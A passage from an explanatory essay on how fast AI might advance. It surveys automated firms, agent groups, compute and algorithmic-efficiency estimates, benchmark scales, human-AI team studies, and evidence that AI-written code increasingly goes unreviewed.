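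There is little sign of the first case at present. Genewein and colleagues point out that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because a group usually consists of one general model with different instructions for each copy. A copy told to act as a tester is no better at testing than the copy that wrote the program. Most of the efficiency gains come from working in parallel. These gains can be large when a task is easy to split, but they don't compound in the same way, since the hundredth copy costs as much to run as the first.

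Developers could change this by training some copies much more deeply for particular jobs. An agent might go through many lifetimes of simulated experience as a chip designer, for example, and the developer could then make as many copies as the work required. Genewein and colleagues see arguments both for and against cooperative improvement becoming important, and leave the question open.

They also suggest that groups might reach superintelligence even if individual systems never got far beyond human level. Individual systems might not get further because models learn mostly from human writing and so may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. They doubt, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. But if one model could not, a million copies with the same gaps would probably fail too. The group could still be superhuman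 at everything that depends on known concepts, which covers most engineering and a great deal of science.

### Patel's automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the idea of an AI organisation furthest in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumed that AI can already do basically anything a person can, so his essay describes what follows general AI, not how it arrives. He was only 25 per cent sure that firms would work roughly as he described.

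Patel's firm could copy an outstanding engineer, with all their experience and judgement, instead of recruiting and training each worker. Because the cost of training would be spread over thousands of copies, the firm could afford to teach each worker far more than any person has time to learn. It could also copy whole teams. If five agents had worked well together on one product, the firm could set a thousand copies of the team to work on a thousand other products.

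Patel expects these workers to differ more in skill than in factual knowledge, because facts take up very little of a model's capacity. He notes that even a small language model holds more facts about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert knows. Complex skills seem to take up much more capacity, which gives the firm a reason to train separate specialists. If he is right, real specialisation among agents could replace the superficial kind that Genewein and colleagues describe.

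Patel gives the example of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees and so relies on filtered reports and about 30,000 middle managers. Copies of an AI Pichai could take over all the managers' jobs, read every proposed change to the company's software and plan every product. Patel thinks this could make a company of that size act much more like a single mind.

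An automated firm could afford to have its managers read everything its workers write. A model needs about as much arithmetic to read text as to write it, so if managers and workers ran on models of the same size, reading all the workers' output once would roughly double the firm's computing bill. Understanding it all together would be much harder. If each of 200,000 workers wrote as much as Epoch AI assumes a person thinks in a working day, they would produce about 48 billion tokens daily. No current model can consider that much text at once. Thousands of copies of the manager would each have to read a part and tell the others what mattered, and this is the step where information gets distorted in human firms.

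Patel proposes merging what the copies learn into a central model, which would absorb their experience through summaries, exchanges of internal representations, or direct changes to its parameters. He predicts that this would nearly eliminate miscommunication. These are guesses about future techniques, and he mentions that unlimited communication might not be best, because having to be brief forces people to work out which information matters and might help AI workers in the same way.

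Patel says little about the weaknesses that copies share. If 30,000 managers are copies of one mind, a flaw in its judgement will affect 30,000 departments at once.

### Why such an organisation could change suddenly

Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. A firm often cannot even preserve its own culture as staff come and go. An automated firm would not have this problem, because its workers, their habits and their records of past decisions would all be software. It could copy a successful division into a new market overnight.

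Automating a firm removes the main reason for expecting organisations to change slowly, which is that workers have to learn each new method, as Japanese factory workers did. In an automated firm, if one agent found a better method, every other agent could be using it the next day.

Even a firm that can copy anything would have to wait for an outside test to learn which changes are improvements worth copying. Patel, again following Branwen, thinks internal planning can be very efficient in the short run but goes wrong without such a test, which in a market economy comes from profits and losses.

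How suddenly such a firm improves could depend on how long it waits for results. Suppose a firm tries out many versions of a division and copies the best, which is 10 per cent more productive than the average. It then varies that version and repeats the process. Productivity doubles after a little more than seven rounds. If each round takes a year because customers need that long to judge the product, doubling takes about seven years. It takes about seven months if a round takes a month, and about a week if software can score each version in a day. A firm that writes programs could therefore improve much faster than one that makes cars, and whatever AI research can measure quickly would improve fastest. However, gains of 10 per cent could not continue indefinitely, and some versions that appeared best would only have been lucky.

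Patel also argues that much larger companies should become efficient if copies of one AI can coordinate with almost no effort. He uses the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because it is often cheaper to organise work internally than to buy it on the market. He doubts that one company would inevitably absorb the whole economy, since the market might then no longer test its decisions. One reader of the essay suggested another limit on growth, based on the fact that workers are also customers. Google sells advertising to businesses that need people with money to spend, so replacing workers throughout the economy could reduce the income that pays for more AI.

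### What would make each form abrupt

The three kinds of organisation need different events to set off a sudden change.

| Form | Who does the work | What could make it change suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive services | Many bounded systems, with people choosing the tasks and judging the results | Developers fill the last important gaps between services |
| Group of agents | Many agents, directed by a market or a central agent | Specialisation starts to save enough computing for the gains to compound |
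| Automated firm | Copies of AI workers and managers | The firm replaces its workers or its methods everywhere at once |

The first possibility could make general AI arrive abruptly even if every part of it arrived gradually. Suppose a typical project needs twenty different skills, and AI can complete it alone only if it has all of them. AI systems with 90 per cent of the skills that projects call for could finish about 12 per cent of projects without help. With 95 per cent of the skills they could finish about 36 per cent of projects, and with 99 per cent they could finish about 82 per cent.

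The same arithmetic applies to a group of agents that are individually weaker than people. One may be good at planning, another at mathematics and a third at checking sources, and together they may be able to do nearly all intellectual work before any one of them can. General AI would then exist first as a group, and its arrival might be hard to date because it could depend as much on the agents learning to work together as on any new model. The economic effect would be smoother than the percentages suggest, since people can supply the missing skills until AI has them.

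An automated firm cannot be the route to the first general AI, because it needs general AI to staff it. But it matters for how fast AI advances afterwards, especially if the firm develops AI. An automated AI laboratory could use each new model in every job as soon as training ended, including deciding what to research and how to organise the researchers. The organisation and the AI would then improve together, and a rapid takeoff could start with improvements in either.

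## Have compute, algorithms and AI ability grown smoothly or in jumps?

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated laboratory, so forecasts of a takeoff rely on the record of laboratories run by people. Genewein and colleagues divide the growth of effective compute into three factors. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Companies have raised their spending on computing hardware about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Researchers have cut the compute needed for a fixed result about threefold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase each year.

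### Spending, chips and algorithms

Because the three factors multiply, their logarithms add up, and this gives each one a share of the total.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.5 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Higher spending | 2.5 | 0.92 | 38% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 1.10 | 45% |
| All three | 11.25 | 2.42 | 100% |

More than two thirds of the growth in physical compute therefore came from organisations' decisions to spend more, and the rest came from cheaper chips. Moravec and Solomonoff based their forecasts on cheaper chips, the smaller factor. Spending depends on boards, investors and lenders, which fits the view that organisations determine how fast AI advances.

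Spending cannot grow at this rate for long. A company that spends $10 billion on hardware this year would have to spend nearly $1 trillion five years from now. If spending levelled off and the other two trends held, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if costs fell fourfold a year, a computation that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

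Other estimates attribute a larger share of the growth to software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of training compute at 4.5-fold a year, the gain from algorithms at threefold, and the gain from post-training at another threefold. Post-training means the further training and tools that developers add after a model's main training run. Multiplied together, these gains come to more than thirtyfold a year, and software accounts for nearly 60 per cent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. But the post-training figure is an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. The compute figure is also uncertain for 2022 to 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

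### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Researchers infer algorithmic progress from how much compute developers used to train each model, what the model can do and when it came out. The simplest method is to choose a level of performance and track the smallest amount of training compute anyone has used to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, newer models could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the training compute, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

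The threefold figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The fit assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given time, which is untrue. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of the researchers behind the estimate, reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

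Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another route. They first combined the results of many tests into one number for each model's ability, C, and then wrote

C = k · ln F + b

where F is the compute used in training, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same ability with their compute divided by e^(Δb/k). To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family contains models of different sizes made in the same way. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

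Because k appears in an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The three families, with only four models each, give separate estimates of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold improvement a year. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives the highest well-known estimate of algorithmic progress. It groups models released from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on a combined index of tests, then draws a line for each score through the models that reached it with record-low compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and some rest on two or three models.

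In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that such a wide spread of estimates showed that the method was unreliable. The reader also argued that two models had distorted the result because their makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author repeated the analysis without those models and got 44-fold instead of 60-fold, with the median still at 16, and the reader withdrew the second objection. Their forecasts were closer than the dispute had suggested, since the author expected the compute needed to reach a given capability to fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200, and the reader's forecast implied a fall of about 13-fold.

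Much of the gap between 3 and 60 arises because the estimates measure different things. MIRI's estimate measures how quickly others can repeat what a leading model has already done. Followers have an advantage because they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation helps rivals copy an ability, but it does not give the leader a better model. A software intelligence explosion depends on how fast the leader would improve with its compute held fixed, and no laboratory has publicly tested this.

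| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5–64 | Main training runs, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | Leading models on a combined scale of ability |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | A best guess for all training, post-training included |
| MIRI | 20 | 2–200 | Catching up with earlier models |

The range in the first row uses data added after the paper came out. Epoch AI's author says he might give a different figure on another day. The evidence supports a severalfold gain each year, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish threefold from tenfold.

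### Many small improvements or a few large ones?

The language models GPT-2, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the two designs, which are not very different. Better data may explain most of the gain. Developers used to train models on raw text from the web, but now they filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and spend billions of dollars on material for the tasks they care about.

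The other explanation is that a few inventions become more valuable as models grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by retraining small language models with one component changed at a time. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

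They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The advantage of the transformer, which replaced the LSTM and underlies today's language models, grew with compute, from about 8-fold at an undemanding level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. When the results are extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold. The move to the transformer accounts for 352-fold of this, and better balancing model size and the amount of training data accounts for another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

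If this is right, a single leap can produce smooth growth in measured efficiency. Suppose an invention's advantage over the old method is proportional to C^0.35, where C is now training compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, the advantage grows by 4.1^0.35, or about 1.6-fold, each year, even without further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues find this pattern in a series of ever larger modern transformers, whose efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM but not at all when measured against a basic transformer of the same size. They conclude that progress was "more punctuated" than the smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design.

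Genewein and colleagues instead attribute the gains largely to many small changes that add up. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also found little sign that newer methods gain more from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained only very small models, so their figures for 2023 depend on extrapolating a trend across several orders of magnitude of compute. According to Epoch AI, models recently improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew, which suggests that better data mattered more than scale. Both explanations are probably partly true.

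The answer affects how much a laboratory full of AI researchers could achieve without more chips. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme case. Normally, researchers model ability as A · T, with A the quality of algorithms and T the training compute. If algorithms pay off only at scale, ability is instead

min(A, T) · T

If T is 10 and A is 5, ability is 50 under either formula. If automated researchers then raise A to 1,000, ability rises 200-fold under the usual formula but only doubles under the second, where the rest of the gain requires a larger cluster. The appendix also offers a reading more favourable to a software explosion. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because growing compute made those algorithms worth finding. With compute fixed, they might look for a different kind.

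They would still need compute to recognise what they had found. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reviewed past research and concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Many estimates of r, the returns to software research, assume threefold progress a year. A true rate nearer tenfold would raise these estimates, but excluding any progress that really came from larger training runs, which is not a return on research, would lower them. *The least understood driver of AI progress* revises the likelihood of an explosion downwards, but still gives a chance of about 15 per cent that software improves 100,000-fold within a year.

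### Falling prices and rising bills

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 to work out what each model would have cost to run on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To separate technical progress from the effect of competition, they looked at models that anyone may download and run, because sellers of these models cannot charge much above cost. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms cut prices about threefold a year.

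Over the same period, the cost of running the newest leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. About half the apparent progress on the science test coincided with higher spending per question, but the share was much smaller for mathematics and programming. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

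Together the two trends can make steady progress feel abrupt to a customer. Suppose a model becomes able to do a certain job, but using it costs $10,000, while a person charges $500. The model's price has to fall 20-fold before anyone switches. At the rates in *The Price of Progress*, that takes 16 to 22 months, and soon afterwards the model costs a small fraction of the person's fee. An employer who looked only at the cheapest way to get the job done would see no change for well over a year and then a sudden one, even though the model could do the job all along.

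### One history on several scales

Measures of ability can mislead in the same way. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and the usual score is the percentage that a model gets right. Ho and colleagues relate the score to the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve as its ability rises, reaching 50 per cent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is large when all the tasks are about equally hard and small when they range from easy to very hard. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which let them compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They also found that their measure of ability, C, tracks METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.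 The horizon is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes of skilled human work.

The table applies both formulas to an invented series of models whose ability rises by half a unit every year. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 2, but α is 2 for the varied benchmark and 8 for the uniform one.

| Year | Ability | Time horizon | Score on the varied benchmark | Score on the uniform benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
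| 0 | 1.0 | 25 seconds | 12% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.6 minutes | 27% | 2% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 16 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 hours | 73% | 98% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 11 hours | 88% | 99.97% |

Ability rises linearly, the time horizon grows exponentially, and the varied benchmark shows gradual progress. Someone who followed only the uniform benchmark would see two years of failure and then complete mastery within the next two. All the columns are accurate, but only the first shows directly whether the pace has changed, and even that assumes a single number can describe ability. Real models have uneven skills. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better at programming than the formula predicted and worse on a test that uses images.

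The real series did speed up once. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by about 0.69 a year afterwards. The obvious cause is the move to models that reason at length, though the estimated break comes some months before the first of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of this measure on a different scale. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the pace after the break at about 15 points a year, and its September 2026 update put it at about 14, so the rate has held roughly steady since the break.

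METR's time horizon has a similar history. According to Tadepalli, it doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. The best models have since neared the limit of what METR's suite can measure. The suite has 31 tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more, but people have completed and timed only five of them, and the longest timed task took 18.5 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's present tasks therefore cannot show whether the best models' horizon has started to double every month.

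The sharpest recent rise in scores was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026 and 30 per cent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's newest model in September, under the same standard conditions. The model scored 99.9 per cent the same day when the testers used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in its context, so the surrounding software can matter as much as months of progress.

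The three scores suggest a fast and fairly even rise, from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent within six months, rather than a single leap. In the S-shaped formula, they correspond to values of α(C − D) of about −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5, a climb of roughly one unit a month in both periods. However, three scores are not many, and a few lucky attempts can easily distort a score near zero.

Whether the rise was unusually fast depends on the benchmark's slope, α. If α is 20, the best models gained about 0.3 units of ability in those months, in line with the trend since 2024. If α is 8, they gained 0.7 units, about a year's progress in half the time. The three scores alone are not enough to tell which value is closer to the truth. The Capabilities Index, which draws on many benchmarks, showed no comparable break over the same months, so the smaller gain seems more likely.

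### Jumps in older technologies

Abrupt progress has precedents outside AI. Heninger's search for overhangs covered only trends that someone had interrupted. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace and colleagues looked for sudden jumps of any kind in several dozen measures of technology, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials become superconductors. They found ten events that each advanced a measure by more than a century of progress on its previous trend. The transatlantic telegraph, for instance, cut the time to send a short message across the ocean from days to hours.

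The atomic bomb was the most extreme case. It raised the energy released per kilogram of explosive by the equivalent of thousands of years of earlier progress. But Grace and colleagues found no clear jump in the energy that a dollar could buy, though the evidence on cost was weak. People in 1945 could have disagreed about whether explosives had just changed suddenly, depending on whether they measured energy per kilogram or per dollar, much as people now disagree about AI.

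The ten events make it hard to argue that technology never jumps, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of a jump in AI, because the researchers chose many of the trends where someone already suspected one. The atomic bomb and the telegraph used physical effects that earlier explosives and ships that carried messages did not. The transformer is probably the nearest equivalent in language models, but on small computers in 2017 it was only a useful improvement. Most of its advantage appeared over the following years, as companies paid for larger training runs. An invention that delivered its full advantage on existing hardware would be much more like the telegraph.

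### Readings that would point to a sudden takeoff

An abrupt arrival of general AI would look different in the data from a sudden takeoff afterwards. Evidence of an abrupt arrival would be a single new model that raises a broad index by several years' worth of progress at once, perhaps 40 points on Epoch AI's scale. A leap on one benchmark is weak evidence, because the S-shaped curve of benchmark scores produces such leaps by itself. In a sudden takeoff, the pace of progress would have to increase repeatedly, with each acceleration coming sooner than the last.

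Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the runs in which nothing had changed. Suppose one period in ten contains a real doubling and the method catches every one. Out of 100 periods, it would raise 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. A takeoff that lasted only a few months could therefore be well advanced before the evidence was convincing.

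Efficiency is the next thing to watch because, in Tadepalli's model, learning its true rate of progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion would look more likely if that rate kept climbing while laboratories added few staff and little compute. Gains that also appeared in small models would be stronger evidence, since they would not have to wait for new data centres. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* proposed that efficiency doubling only once in five years would be a sign of the opposite. In recent estimates for leading models, only the small part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale looks that slow.

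The cost of running leading models also matters, because if they became better and cheaper to run in the same release, the early scarcity that Ord thinks possible would not occur.

The clearest test of a software explosion would come if compute stopped growing, either because investors pulled back or because chips ran short. Ho and colleagues estimate that better software alone would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with an average of about 0.55 when compute was also growing. If ability kept rising by 0.6 units a year or more without growth in compute, the case for a software explosion would be much stronger than it is now. A fall to 0.1 would mean that most of the progress credited to better algorithms had come from spending on larger machines.

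## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

No AI laboratory yet runs without people, so the pace of AI progress depends partly on how well people and AI work together. An organisation has good reason to keep people on a team if they improve on what the AI would do alone, but the work then cannot go much faster than the people do. If they make the results worse, the organisation can improve both speed and quality by removing them, and it might then change very quickly.

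### Augmentation and synergy

A human-AI team achieves augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates the difference with an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people who could see the AI's answers 69 per cent. The team achieved augmentation but not synergy, so the AI alone would have been more accurate. When the same researchers asked people to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, which is synergy.

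A weaker partner can improve a team only by knowing when to overrule the stronger one. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, a person answers them with accuracy h, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in this share of cases:

a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

If the person settles every disagreement, the team beats the AI only if the person picks the right side more often than the AI is right in those cases. With the hotel figures, the two would disagree on 48 per cent of reviews, and the AI would be right in 69 per cent of those disagreements. The team's overall accuracy, also 69 per cent, implies that people picked the right side only about 60 per cent of the time. If the AI's overall accuracy rose to 95 per cent and the person's did not change, the person would have to pick the right side in more than 94 per cent of disagreements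 to improve on the AI alone.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer during the game. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but that they drew 3–3 with computers. The computers protected both players from simple blunders, which took away much of his advantage in calculation.

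In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the programs. He also noted that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. That same year, Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the best players in the world, by 5½ points to ½. Human-computer teams were therefore doing better than either people or computers alone, even though computers were already much stronger than people at chess.

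People could still help because they knew where the programs were weak. Chess programs of that time calculated short sequences almost perfectly, but they often misjudged blocked positions and plans that took many moves to work. A person could notice this and make the program analyse a promising move more deeply. As programmers removed these weaknesses, a person who rejected the program's move was more and more likely to be wrong. The writer Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42 at a freestyle event in 2014, though these totals depend on how many of each took part.

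The best recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs. Nearly all games between leading players now end in draws. If human guidance still added much strength, the players who guide programs best should win more often. However, the programs may play so well that a slightly better move no longer changes the result, in which case the results would not reveal a small human contribution. The advantage of adding a human probably faded during the 2010s, a decade or more after Deep Blue's victory.

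### What the experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI that classify or predict. It measures performance differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

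The same researchers have since updated their work for generative AI, which produces text, images or programs. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the results, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers included | 74 | 420 |
| Team compared with the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
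| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. In both reviews, AI helped people on average, but the teams did worse than the better of the two working alone. The 2026 finding that teams did worse is less secure than it looks from the number of papers, because only 171 of the review's 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The intervals also overlap too much to show that synergy has become rarer. The 2026 review accepts only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of its experiments probably tested models well behind the best of 2026.

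In the earlier review, teams did worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but slightly better when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it came from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines inspiration, which people can supply, with routine detail that AI can fill in.

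The relative strength of the person and the AI mattered even more. Teams did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People who were better at the task were probably also better at judging when to ignore the AI. The pattern fits the arithmetic of disagreements, and it implies that as AI improves, this arrangement will do worse relative to whichever of the two is better alone.

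Giving each partner a separate part of the job might work better. Only three experiments in the 2024 review did this according to a fixed plan, too few to support a conclusion. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found more synergy where people and AI divided the work. They warn that these experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways, so the finding doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

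Trials in companies usually test only whether people do better with AI than without it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies chose at random which developers could use an AI assistant that suggested code. Those with access completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though the margin of error runs from roughly 6 to 46 per cent. The trials did not measure how the assistant would have done without the developers.

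### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He chose to measure output by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a package of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to inspect, and merging adds it to the company's software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

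The company met its target after ten months, when each engineer was merging 2.31 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI may not have caused all of this increase, so the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 per cent when developers started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The main estimate is that AI had multiplied their output by 1.46 by April 2026.

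That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant. He and his colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But the company was unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited budgets for the tools and a lot of new code. The estimated gain was 44 per cent in collections of code created since 2022, but only 12 per cent, and possibly zero, in older ones.

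Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share that people commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and people approved many of the rest without comment.

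The company did not see a sudden fall in quality. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a fault soon after merging AI-written code than to add a new feature. This is weak evidence that the missing human reviews had added little. However, the study could not measure security holes or badly organised code, which can take years to cause trouble.

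Other organisations also accept a lot of AI-written code without human inspection. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

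### Why more code did not bring as many products

Even a reviewed and merged code change is not yet a product that anyone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

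AI that completes lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 per cent. The total gain was 140 per cent with agents that write code alongside the developer, and 180 per cent with agents that work unattended. But developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more finished versions of their software. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers did not estimate the effect of unattended agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software themselves. It is therefore fairer to compare the 140 per cent gain in commits with the 30 per cent gain in releases.

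Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to people's work in the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort, which corresponds to σ in Tadepalli's model, is only 0.25, so extra code makes up for very little missing human effort. In an illustration with one stage and equal weights, output is

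(½ · C⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is the human effort that turns it into a product, both equal to 1 at the start. The exponent is −3 because (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If C doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

Coordination can also reduce the gain. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size. The company's gains grew over many months as developers learned to use the tools, which suggests that some of the delay is temporary. Demirer suggests that firms form smaller teams, which need less coordination, and move staff from writing code to reviewing, releasing and maintaining it.

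Demand limits what the remaining gain is worth, because a firm that makes twice as many products may not have twice as many customers. The number of new applications rose from 2025 onward in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the store for Google's Chrome browser. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four markets that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The extra applications may be worse, or people may need time to find them.

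Bottlenecks this strong would slow a software intelligence explosion but might not prevent it. If σ were 0.25 instead of 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.8, which is still above the threshold of one. The figure of 0.25 comes from open-source software, so it may not apply to AI research.

### Teams of AI agents

An organisation short of human reviewers could use more AI agents instead. It is hard to tell from ordinary demonstrations whether agents work better as a team, because a team usually uses more computing than a single agent. Several studies have tried to give teams and single agents the same amount.

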